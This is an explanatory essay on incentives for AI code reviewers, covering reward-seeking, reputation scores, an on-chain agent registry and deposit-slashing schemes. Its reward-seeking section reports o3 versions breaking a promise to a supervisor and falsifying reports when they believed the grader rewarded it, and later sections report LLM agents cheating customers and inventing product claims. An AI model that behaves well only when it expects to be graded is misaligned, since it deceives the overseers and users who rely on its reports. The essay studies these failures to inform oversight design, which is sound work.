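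Even with a perfect grader, a mistake may surface too late to penalize the model that made it. A security hole approved in March might be found in November, after the company has replaced the model that approved it. Training the replacement on the case may help future reviews, but the penalty then falls on a model that didn't make the mistake. To train the reviewer before release, the company has to use early signs of trouble, such as failed tests or an expert's opinion, or old changes with known outcomes. Those outcomes are real, but they may already be in the model's training data, and new tools and attackers will bring different faults.

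### Learning to please the grader

A reviewer can earn high training rewards by judging code well, or by working out what the grader is likely to reward and doing that. Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. Both lead to the same verdicts as long as the grader rewards sound judgement. But a reward-seeking reviewer that expected its grader to check only whether the tests pass might approve a change despite noticing a fault that no test covers.

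Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which had no safety training, and gave them new beliefs about who wanted what:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one option and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership or the model's users, preferred the opposite. A second set reversed the preferences.
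2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. They didn't put the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might suspect a test.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what users like. A model that learned only that its grader liked a certain coding style might reasonably assume that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake.

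In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty. When the documents reversed those preferences, the rate was 9%. For a version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

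The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted finished tasks. The documents therefore made an already dishonest model behave honestly, but mainly when it believed honesty would earn the reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, the models sided more and more with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, their choices changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had just become better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on some tasks but weak or mixed on others, and it comes from a single training run of a model that is no longer current.

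vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, didn't find the effect when trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reinforcement learning may produce reward-seeking only under some conditions, and variety in the training tasks could be one of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. The variety of training tasks could be one of those pressures. If a model makes 100,000 attempts in training, split evenly between tasks, ten kinds of task get 10,000 attempts each, while 1,000 kinds get only 100 each. A habit that helps with one kind of task, such as checking the units in a cache, therefore has fewer chances to be rewarded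 when training is more varied. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind of task, so all 100,000 attempts can reinforce it. They can also reinforce useful general habits such as reading carefully, so varied training need not produce a reward-seeker.

Training on many new kinds of code is also an obvious remedy for a reviewer whose calibration fails on unfamiliar work, but it may both improve calibration and increase reward-seeking. Adding cases that expose a reward-seeker is difficult, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict on those cases still earns the full reward.

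A reward-seeking reviewer would have part of the motive that scoring rules rely on. It would have a reason to state its confidence honestly if it expected to be scored under a proper scoring rule. But it might stop being careful with work that it expects nobody to score, and it might ignore harm that comes too late to affect its score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one type of reward-seeker that chooses whatever earns more reward in the current training episode. The chance of a fault surfacing six months later would give such a reviewer no reason to read more carefully.

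A team could adapt the test to approvals before it lets a reviewer merge changes. It would teach one copy of the model that the grader rewards quick approvals while the company wants caution, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then review the same changes, which contain planted faults. If the first copy lets many more faults through, the model's good record depends on what it believes about its grader, and the team shouldn't expect the same care once the reviewer concludes that nobody is grading.

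## Reputation scores

A reputation score is a number, based on a reviewer's past conduct, that determines how much future work or trust the reviewer gets. Training shapes a reviewer before it starts work, but the score keeps changing afterwards. If a careless approval lowers the score, the reviewer may lose future work, and that possible loss gives it a stake in what it approves.

A score can also be useful when no reviewer cares about it. Suppose a company splits its code changes equally between two AI reviewers, one that catches 90% of faults and one that catches 60%. Together they catch 75%. If the company publishes their scores and teams start sending 90% of changes to the better reviewer, the share of faults caught rises to 87%. Neither reviewer has become more careful; the gain comes entirely from teams using the scores as evidence of which reviewer is better. Meta's 60-day rule for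 runbooks works in the same way, and would protect Meta just as well if no model knew about it.

A reputation score works as an incentive only if it changes how the model reviews. The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, has to include the score or a description of what the model has lost because of it.

### When a good name is worth protecting

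Game theorists study this kind of incentive with repeated games, in which people face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. Suppose a reviewer in good standing gets a benefit *r* in every period, such as a fee. Skimming saves it *g* today. With probability *d* the company catches it and gives it no more work. A benefit one period away is worth *D* times as much to the reviewer as the same benefit today, with *D* between 0 and 1, and a benefit two periods away is worth *D*² times as much. The future benefits at risk are then worth

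*Dr* + *D*²*r* + *D*³*r* + … = *Dr*/(1 − *D*).

Skimming loses the reviewer this sum with probability *d*, so care pays when

*g* ≤ *d* · *D* · *r*/(1 − *D*).

This is the diligence condition when the penalty is the loss of future benefits and the company never blames a careful reviewer. If *g* is 1, *r* is 0.2 and *D* is 0.9, the future benefits are worth 1.8. If the company catches half of all skimming, a reviewer who skims loses 0.9 on average, which is less than *g*, so the reviewer does better to skim. If it catches 60%, the average loss is 1.08, and the reviewer does better to be careful. If *D* is zero, because the reviewer doesn't look beyond the present call, the right-hand side is zero and the reviewer always does better to skim, however much future work depends on the score.

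*D* reflects both the reviewer's patience and its chance of being replaced. A reviewer with a 10% chance of being replaced each period has a *D* of at most 0.9, even if it values next year as much as today. If a period is a month and the company replaces its model every three or four months on average, *D* is about 0.7 and the future benefits are worth only 0.47. That is less than skimming saves, so the reviewer would skim even if the company caught it every time.

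Unfair blame weakens the incentive in two ways. If the company wrongly drops a careful reviewer 5% of the time, good standing doesn't last as long, which cuts the value of future benefits from 1.8 to 1.24. Being careful also does less to reduce the risk of being dropped, because careful reviewers can be dropped too. The company would have to catch about 86% of skimming to make care worthwhile, up from 56%.

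### Names that cost nothing to replace

The calculation assumes that a disgraced reviewer can't return under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined what happens when it can. They had in mind early internet auction sites and support groups, where people could easily create a new identity.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can look up the history of every name. When names are permanent, people can sustain cooperation by cheating only those who misbehaved in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheat can take the 2 and return under another name with a clean record.

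Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept bad treatment from established members. A new name is then worth less than an old one in good standing, so people protect the name they have. But honest newcomers are treated badly too, which lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95 if a tenth of the members leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better.

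The reviewer in the earlier example would have to pay much heavier dues. If the company catches 60% of skimming and a new name earns nothing at first, careful reviewing is more profitable than skimming only if the unpaid stretch lasts at least 25 periods. With weekly periods, every honest new model would have to work for nearly six months before it earned anything, and a newer model might well have replaced it by then.

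An entry fee for each new name avoids the unpaid work, but it keeps poorer people out and may not deter richer ones. Friedman and Resnick preferred what they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per community for them. With suitable encryption, the intermediary doesn't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom.

An intermediary can check whether a person has applied before, but defining what counts as the same model is much harder. A company can run 1,000 copies of one model under 1,000 names. A bad approval then damages one score and leaves the other 999 untouched, although every copy shares the weakness that caused it. If all the copies share one name, one bad approval hardly changes the score. The company can also give a model with a bad score a new account and a slightly different prompt, or replace the weights behind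 a trusted name.

A certified identifier could go to the company that runs the model, since the company is easier to identify, but the company would then hold most of the stake. The same is true if names can be sold, because an AI reviewer's owner would collect the price, not the model. The hope of a sale does give an owner a reason to protect a name until they leave. However, Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Tadelis, who found that good names can pass from more skilled owners to less skilled ones, which makes the names weaker evidence.

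### Models that see each other's records

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would cooperate in games where each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. In single games, all six models cheated throughout. The paper then tested four remedies. In the reputation version, each model met new partners every round, and its prompt included the partner's past interactions. The other remedies were repeated play with one partner, a mediator that could act for the players, and contracts with payments attached.

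Contracts and mediation worked best, and cooperation based on repeated play fell drastically when partners varied, which is discouraging for a reviewer whose users keep changing. But the models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs, which suggests that a model instructed to pursue a goal can at least reason about how its reputation affects that goal. Cooperation also rose when the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common. This gain came from changing the mix of models, and a reputation score has a similar effect when it sends work to better reviewers.

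In Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 traded goods for up to 200 rounds. They were told to maximise their own gains, with no obligation to cooperate. In one of eight versions, every agent's prompt showed a public reputation score for each trader. Each score started at 1. After each trade, the new score was 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest result, which was 1 for an honest trade and 0 for cheating.

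A score like this recovers quickly. Cheating once lowers it from 1 to 0.9, and seven honest trades restore half of the loss. If partners cut their business in proportion to the drop in score, the cheater would lose about one trade's worth of business in total. The most effective of the eight versions used a neutral mediator to carry out trades for agents that chose it. Public scores didn't rank first in *CoopEval* either.

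### When customers can't judge the work

Some services, which economists call credence goods, are hard to judge even after they are delivered. A driver may never find out whether the part a mechanic replaced was faulty. Code review has the same problem, since a team rarely learns what a more careful reviewer would have found. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, built markets for such services in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four experts and four customers.

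Each customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes only small problems. An expensive one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. A successful treatment is worth $10 to the customer. An expert can under-treat by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, over-treat by using the expensive one on a small problem, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. A reviewer that skims a change and bills for a thorough review is overcharging, and if the change needed a thorough review, it is also under-treating.

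Each market lasted 16 rounds. In half of the markets the experts kept fixed labels, so a customer could recognise one that had treated it badly, and in the other half the labels changed every round. There was no public score, and customers had only their own history of prices, choices and payoffs. Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' instructions, and ran 15 markets for each combination.

The table shows how fixed labels changed the experts' intended treatment and billing when no rules limited what they could do. Figures are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

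| Experts' instructions | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own income | −0.4* | – | −1.8 |
| No stated objective | −5.7 | – | −2.1 |
| Care only about fairness | +1.3* | +21.6 | +0.2* |
| Maximise everyone's income | −7.4 | +11.3 | −11.7 |

Reputation reduced some kinds of dishonesty, mostly only slightly, but it also led the two groups of better-intentioned experts to over-treat more. The code review equivalent would be running GitHub's $7.90 review on a spelling correction, which looks careful but wastes money. When customers could see which treatment they had received, however, reputation made the fairness-minded experts over-treat less and under-treat more.

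The instructions mattered far more than the labels. With fixed labels, experts told to maximise their own income under-treated every customer with a big problem, while those told to care about fairness under-treated such customers less than 5% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same basic design, human experts under-treated 73% of these customers without reputation and 64% with it.

The table covers what the experts planned for every customer, including those who went elsewhere, so it isolates the effect on the experts' behaviour. Reputation was an unreliable guide to which expert to choose. Customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to cheap experts that cheated them. When the experts were maximising their own income, the four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds with fixed labels and $160 without. They could have earned $102 by staying out of the market.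 When the experts had no stated objective, fixed labels instead raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

Experts rarely lost customers for cheating, so *d* in the repeated-game condition was close to zero. The players also knew that round 16 was the last. An expert has no reputation to protect in the final round, so customers should expect it to cheat then, whatever it did in round 15. It therefore gains nothing by being honest in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory predicted that reputation would make no difference to self-interested experts, and it made very little. The experiment is better evidence that reputation fails when customers ignore it than that models can't respond to it.

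### Penalties based on complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did put the score in the prompt. Four models, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, each played a merchant that revised a product listing over six rounds to sell as much as possible. A merchant could attract buyers by inventing features, such as waterproofing. The platform couldn't check these claims and relied on complaints, including some that satisfied buyers made by mistake.

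A company is in a similar position when it hears that an approved change caused trouble but can't tell whether the reviewer was careless. If every complaint lowers the score, careful reviewers suffer too. Yang and colleagues therefore ignored complaints up to a threshold *τ* and set the penalty above it at

*c* × (1 + *λs*) × (*x* − *τ*),

where *x* is the complaint rate, *s* is the merchant's current rating from 0 to 1, *c* sets the overall severity and *λ* makes the penalty harsher for highly rated merchants. They set *τ* at about 7.5% and *λ* at about 3.6. An honest merchant that draws mistaken complaints from 5% of buyers loses nothing. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a merchant with a perfect rating loses 0.46*c*, while one with a rating near zero loses about 0.1*c*. The extra severity makes up for buyers checking trusted sellers less closely, which the researchers assumed rather than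 measured.

With the threshold, honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 89% under the same rule without it. But a reviewer could still be a little careless without penalty, and the method, like a count of reverts, misses faults that nobody notices.

All the merchants saw their star rating every round. They were told in their prompt that sales depended on it, but not that false claims would lower it. The researchers compared merchants whose ratings could fall with merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they did. Both groups received a neutral note at the same moments. The penalty for false claims made almost no difference to how much the merchants made up.

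A different note worked. After a merchant's rating fell, the system added a note that attributed the fall to the merchant's latest change and instructed the merchant to undo that change. When the system kept repeating the lesson in later rounds, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without the repetition, merchants went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

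Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The models may have been following an instruction, since the note told the merchant what to do and no group received the same note while its rating stayed high. When the prompt instead explained every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, the models often mentioned this in their reasoning, but about half of the claims they added were still false.

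None of the four models is among today's strongest, and a stronger one might work out why its score had fallen. Until somebody shows that, a team that wants a score to influence its reviewer would do better to identify the approval that lowered it and explain what the reviewer missed than to rely on displaying the score. That explanation is feedback as much as a penalty, though.

The rating could protect buyers even if merchants don't change their behavior. In the simulation, a poorly rated merchant sells less, so one that keeps lying misleads fewer people. Similarly, a reviewer that never improved would do less harm if it received less and less work.

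### A public registry for AI agents

A company that scores its own reviewers controls their identities and records, so its scores are easier to protect than scores shared among strangers. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed a public registry in *ERC-8004* to help AI agents from different organisations decide whom to trust. An agent here means a model plus its memory, tools and account. The registry runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls, and it launched on Ethereum, one of the largest, in January 2026. An agent that reviews code could register, collect ratings from the teams that hire it and show them to the next team.

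ERC-8004 has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token, the reputation registry stores ratings, and the validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. An agent's owner can sell the token, and the ratings stay attached to the number. The owner can also put a different model behind the same identity, or register a new identity for just the price of a transaction.

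A later draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, and warned that fake accounts could still inflate scores. The version that launched doesn't require authorisation. It stops an agent's owner or operator from rating the agent directly, but the owner can still open another account and rate it from there.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the identity and reputation records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

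The ratings don't share a scale. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5, others rate from 0 to 100, and some use the rating field to record an agent's revenue. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of the ratings the user selects, so one extreme rating can determine the result. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

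Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would help less than it seems. An agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* can reach a target *t* by adding

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

perfect ratings. With four ratings averaging 80, four more would raise it to 90. The typical agent needed only one. The median cost of a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

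On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so there is usually no way to tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent. Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers' accounts got their first funds, and flagged groups that shared a source as probably coordinated. The flagged groups included 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a platform that gives its users their first coins might create the same pattern. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks automated. Without the flagged ratings, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings left.

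The Ethereum records may carry some information. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations after statistical adjustment. This doesn't necessarily mean they do better work, because activity also attracts ratings. A high score on the registry is very weak evidence that an agent would be a good reviewer.

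The score is also a weak incentive. An owner who can repair a bad score for a few cents has little reason to prevent one, though the records don't show whether any agent behaved differently because of its score. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings backed by a real transaction, limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder, and replacing the average with a statistic that is harder to manipulate, such as the median. The median alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could control the score of an agent with 1,552 honest ratings by adding roughly as many fake ones, which would cost about $4 at Base's prices. Xiong and colleagues also recommend making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example by having raters put up money that they forfeit if someone successfully disputes the rating.

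## Deposits forfeited when an approval proves wrong

Under a deposit scheme, a reviewer locks up a sum of money before giving its verdict and loses it if the verdict proves wrong. This loss is harder to undo than a bad reputation score, which the reviewer's owner can repair for a few cents. Blockchain developers call the forfeiture slashing, and several proposals for AI reviewers borrow the idea.

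### From deposit to refund

Take the version of the product cache that can show customers a renamed product's old name for up to a minute. A staked approval of that change might go like this:

1. The reviewer locks $100 in an account that neither it nor the author of the change controls. On a blockchain, a smart contract (a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules) can do this.
2. The reviewer reads the change and signs its approval, so that it can't deny the verdict later.
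3. The team merges the change, and a challenge period of 30 days begins. Anyone who thinks the approval was wrong can dispute it, usually by putting up money too.
4. On day nine, a support engineer renames a product, sees the old name and files a challenge. A judge, a panel or an agreed test then decides who is right.
5. If the challenge succeeds, the reviewer forfeits the $100 and the engineer receives part of it. If the challenge fails, the engineer pays. If nobody files one within 30 days, the reviewer gets the $100 back.

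If the challenge period lasts 30 days, the reviewer keeps its deposit when a fault surfaces on day 31. A longer period would catch more faults, but it would also tie up the reviewer's money for longer.

### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose careful review costs $2, and the reviewer forfeits its deposit after 10% of careless approvals and 1% of careful ones. Careful review then reduces the average loss by 9% of the deposit. Under the diligence condition, careful review is worth its cost once the deposit reaches $2/0.09, or about $22.

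A $22 deposit outweighs only the temptation to save $2. If somebody offers the reviewer $10,000 for an approval, the deposit must outweigh the bribe as well, which takes $10,002/0.09, or about $111,000. This assumes a bribed approval is no more likely to lead to forfeiture than a careless one. But most changes approved carelessly are sound, whereas a bribe usually means something is wrong with the change. If bribed approvals led to forfeiture 80% of the time, a deposit of about $12,700 would be enough. However, an attacker who can spend $10,000 on a bribe can probably also hide the fault well, which would make forfeiture less likely.

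Honest reviewers also need a fee, or they won't take part. A careful approval costs them $2 plus, on average, 1% of the deposit.

| What the deposit must outweigh | Deposit | Lowest fee per review |
|---|---|---|
| $2 saved by skimming | $22 | $2.22 |
| $10,000 bribe, 10% chance of forfeiture | $111,000 | $1,113 |
| $10,000 bribe, 80% chance of forfeiture | $12,700 | $129 |

The fee has to cover lost interest too. At 5% a year, $111,000 would earn about $460 in 30 days and $2,800 in six months.

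Most of the $1,113 fee compensates careful reviewers for the deposits they will sometimes lose. If their chance of forfeiture fell from 1% to 0.1%, the fee would fall to about $103. A team may therefore save more by making its rulings fairer than by negotiating the fee. It should also pay the same fee for a rejection, so that the reviewer has no reason to prefer approval. Charging for wrong rejections would then keep the reviewer from rejecting everything, so the team should do that too.

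Small deposits may not attract challengers. If a successful challenger receives 30% of a $22 deposit, the reward is less than $7, which doesn't pay for an hour of investigation. Annoyed customers may report faults without a reward, but they are unlikely to find a security hole.

### Auditors who stake tokens on AI skills

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and programs that review skills put down deposits. A skill is a package of instructions and tools that an AI agent can load, and a malicious one might tell the agent to steal passwords.

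In the SIGIL scheme, a developer submits a skill and pays for the review. At least five auditors claim the job by staking tokens, the scheme's own currency. Each auditor examines the skill by any method, including a language model, and signs a vote of safe, unsafe or abstain. Each vote is weighted by the auditor's reputation, which starts at 100 and can rise to 1,000. The scheme approves the skill if safe votes carry at least 60% of the weight, not counting abstentions.

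Auditors are first judged wrong if they are on the losing side of the vote, and each of them forfeits 2*R*, where *R* is the base reward for the job. Those on the winning side each earn *R* times their reputation divided by the maximum reputation, minus a small charge. If the skill then causes no trouble during a monitoring period, everyone who voted that it was safe gains 15 reputation points.

Later evidence can lead to a second audit. If that audit reverses an approval, the auditors who voted safe each lose 30 points and forfeit 2*R*. The challenger who brought the evidence gets 30% of the forfeited money, the auditors who voted unsafe share 40%, and the scheme's treasury keeps the rest. If the second audit confirms the approval, the challenger pays for the audit.

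These terms disadvantage new auditors. An auditor with full reputation breaks even if it votes with the winning side 67% of the time, but a new one must do so 95% of the time.

Shen and colleagues tested the incentives with a mathematical game and a simulation. The game assumes that all other auditors vote truthfully and that any bribe is smaller than the forfeiture. These assumptions guarantee that honest voting is more profitable. The simulation followed 20 auditors over 600 rounds, with five voting in each round. Auditors who always voted correctly went from 100 tokens to 189. Those who were correct 80% of the time reached 148, and malicious ones who were correct 30% of the time lost all their tokens.

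Each simulated auditor had fixed habits, so the experiment could show which auditors would run out of money, but not whether a deposit makes anyone more careful. It also paid every auditor as if they had full reputation, but the 80% group finished with a reputation of about 327, and at that level the scheme's own formula requires 86% accuracy to break even. In a separate simulation, Shen and colleagues raised the forfeiture to 4*R*, and auditors who were correct 80% of the time lost about 65 tokens over 600 rounds, so heavy penalties can drive out useful reviewers along with bad ones.

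The researchers also measured detection on 1,079 real skills, but without any staking, so the results aren't evidence about deposits. Six automated methods had one vote each, and a skill needed four safe votes to be approved. Together they missed 1.5% of the malicious skills and blocked 4.5% of the harmless ones. The best single method missed 5.7% and blocked no harmless skills. This is a good argument for combining methods, although automated scanners had also helped to select and label the skills.

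### TRUST and its model-run seats

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scheme for checking AI reasoning, and a longer paper of the same title (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended it. The scheme splits a model's written reasoning into steps and sends each step to ordinary programs, language models or human experts, depending on its difficulty. Auditors submit sealed votes so that they can't copy one another. A step passes if auditors who hold about two-thirds of the panel's stake vote to pass it.

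The panel's result also determines who was wrong. A human auditor who disagrees with it pays a penalty with probability

*p*ₘᵢₙ + (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the auditor's reputation, from 0 to 1. An auditor with a perfect reputation faces the minimum probability, and one with no reputation faces the maximum.

In the researchers' example, a correct vote earns 6, and a wrong vote carries a 20% to 50% chance of a penalty of 8, depending on the voter's reputation. They assume that honest experts are wrong 30% of the time. Even with the worst reputation, and so a 50% chance of the penalty, such an expert earns an average of 3 per step (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8). A saboteur with the same reputation who is always wrong loses an average of 4.

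These payoffs deter sabotage but reward auditors who approve steps without reading them. Between 70% and 85% of reasoning steps are correct, according to the 2025 paper. Suppose the figure is 80% and the panel always reaches the right result. An auditor who passes every step unread will be right 80% of the time and earn about 4.4 per step. An honest expert who reads everything and is right 70% of the time will earn about 3.5. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest planting known errors. With these figures, more than one step in eight would have to be a planted error before passing everything unread became less profitable than honest work.

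The panel can also be wrong. The 2026 paper considers five human experts, each with a 10% chance of being a saboteur, and a step that needs four correct votes. It puts the chance of getting those votes at about 85%, but its own formula gives 39%. If a sound step gets fewer than four correct votes, the experts who rightly voted to pass it are counted as wrong and may have to pay.

Reputation and slashing in TRUST apply only to the human seats. Model-based auditors have to stake tokens too, but Huang and colleagues set the share of dishonest ones at zero because "we assume no adversarial behavior for automated systems". Their proof that honest auditors profit and dishonest ones lose therefore doesn't cover the models. Perhaps to keep the mathematics simple, they treat a model as an instrument with a 5% error rate, whereas they expect humans to respond to money. TRUST doesn't explain how a deposit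 would change what a model does.

The experiments don't fill this gap. On 200 samples of reasoning with known errors, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among models. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes to imitate corrupt auditors, the figures fell to 63.4% and 61.4%. In a trial with 15 doctoral students and ten mathematics problems, students, models and programs together did better than students alone. These experiments compare ways of organising a panel. The auditors' profits and losses come from calculation and simulation, not from people or models with money at risk.

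### Evidence Markets and the challenger's deposit

In the markets that Hossain and colleagues propose, the deposit comes from the person challenging a decision, and the AI judge stakes nothing. Traders bet on a question, such as which AI model is best at some task, and submit evidence. The judge accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and gives its reasons. Traders then have a limited time to dispute the decision, and they bid for the right to do so by offering stakes. The winning bidder writes a counter-argument, and the same judge rules again after reading the whole exchange. If the judge reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the platform keeps the stake.

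This design requires little of the model. The judge has to recognise a good argument when somebody is willing to pay for the chance to make it, but it doesn't have to fear a loss.

But the judge also decides whether it was wrong the first time. If the stake is $100 and the reward is $20, a challenge is worth filing only if its chance of success is above 83%. A trader who has spotted a real mistake won't challenge it if the judge seems likely to repeat it. A trader whose bets would gain $5,000 from a reversal can profitably file a challenge with only a 5% chance of success. Hossain and colleagues accept that the judge is "a centralized point of failure", and they expect its errors to become rarer as models improve. They prove results about the market's payoffs, but they offer the dispute procedure as a practical proposal and don't test it.

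### When the majority decides who was wrong

SIGIL and TRUST both penalise auditors for disagreeing with the result, whether or not the result is right. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar penalty for people who review test questions for AI models. Reviewers would put up collateral and could lose it for "systematic deviation from consensus". They could also see one another's reviews, which would make it easy to copy the majority.

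Suppose an auditor in SIGIL has full reputation, finds a fault, and knows that the other four will miss it. Voting unsafe costs the auditor 2*R* immediately. If somebody later proves the fault, the four approvers forfeit 8*R* in total, and the dissenter receives 3.2*R* of it. Voting safe earns *R* immediately but costs 2*R* if the fault is later proved. Leaving reputation aside, the honest vote, unsafe, has the higher expected return only if the chance of later proof is above 58%.

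Dissent pays even less if two of five equally weighted auditors see the fault. Each forfeits 2*R* and later recovers at most 1.2*R*, so both lose money even though they were right. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that dissenters may not recover their losses in full, and rely on a reputation bonus to make up the difference. Three colluding auditors could approve a malicious skill and collect their rewards while the two honest ones paid the penalty.

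A panel of AI reviewers could produce the same result without collusion, since models tend to make the same mistakes. Sealed votes, as in TRUST, prevent copying, but they don't help when several models miss the same fault independently.

Rulings are more reliable when anyone can check them. Ethereum slashes the deposits of those who run its network only for offences that their own signed messages prove, such as voting for two conflicting versions of the ledger. A wrong approval rarely leaves such clear proof. Sometimes a challenger can provide nearly as clear proof by writing a test that the approved code fails, which would be easy in the case of the renamed product. But the reviewer could still argue that showing an old name for a minute does no harm. To settle such disputes fairly, the team has to write down what counts as a fault before anyone stakes money.

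### Harm larger than the deposit

The reviewer can lose no more than its deposit, however much harm a bad approval causes. If an approved change costs a company $10 million, a $22 deposit covers almost none of the loss. It is also too small to encourage expensive checks. Suppose another $500 of testing would lower the chance of that failure from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would save the company $50,000 on average, but the reviewer only 11 cents. Even if every failure led to forfeiture, the deposit would have to be $100,000 before the testing saved the reviewer as much as it cost.

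SIGIL bases the forfeiture on the cost of the review rather than the possible damage. The base reward has a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the skill, because long texts cost more to examine. A three-line skill with access to a company's payroll therefore carries a smaller penalty than a long one that formats recipes. The penalty also doesn't depend on how many people install the skill. If 100,000 users lose $50 each, they lose $5 million in total, but the auditors who approved the skill forfeit the same few tokens as they would if the skill had one user.

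A selective reviewer can treat the deposit as the price of letting a fault through, and a larger deposit can only raise that price. Insurance and liability can draw on money beyond the deposit.

### What wealth can buy

Large deposits exclude reviewers who can't afford them, including some who judge well. They may also give rich reviewers more power. In TRUST, an auditor's stake affects both how likely it is to be selected and how much its vote counts. An auditor that doubles its stake in a large network is chosen about twice as often, and its vote carries up to twice the weight each time, so its influence can rise almost fourfold. Huang and colleagues' safety proof doesn't capture this, because it counts every seat equally.

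Shen and colleagues leave stakes out of the vote for this reason, and give newcomers little weight. In their simulations with 40% of the auditors malicious, the panel approved 0.84% of malicious skills when newcomers started with 10% of the maximum reputation, and 7.89% when they started with 40% of the maximum.

A patient attacker with money can still acquire reputation. Each successful approval earns 15 points, so an account needs about 60 of them to rise from 100 to 1,000, or somewhat more because reputation slowly decays. An attacker could run many accounts, review ordinary skills honestly until every account had full weight, and earn rewards in the meantime.

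The same penalty also hurts some reviewers more than others. Losing $1,000 might cost a freelance reviewer a month's rent, while a large company would hardly notice. Hossain and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the stakes in their disputes, which would curb the richest bidders, and a lower limit, which would discourage frivolous challenges. But an upper limit low enough to keep the contest fair may be too low to deter a large company.

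### Whose money the reviewer loses

When an AI reviewer deposits $1,000, the money comes from somebody else, usually its operator. A model can control a digital wallet, but the operator can normally empty the wallet, replace the model or shut it down. If the reviewer approves a bad change, the operator loses the $1,000.

A deposit that the operator forfeits can make reviews more careful, because the operator chooses the model, writes the instructions, and decides how much computation to buy and which changes to leave to people. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 approvals a month with a deposit of $100 on each. If an extra $2 of computation per review cuts the forfeiture rate from 10% to 1%, the operator spends $20,000 and saves $90,000 in deposits. With 10,000 cases, the operator can measure that improvement, which a person who reviews a few changes a week might never notice in their own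 record.

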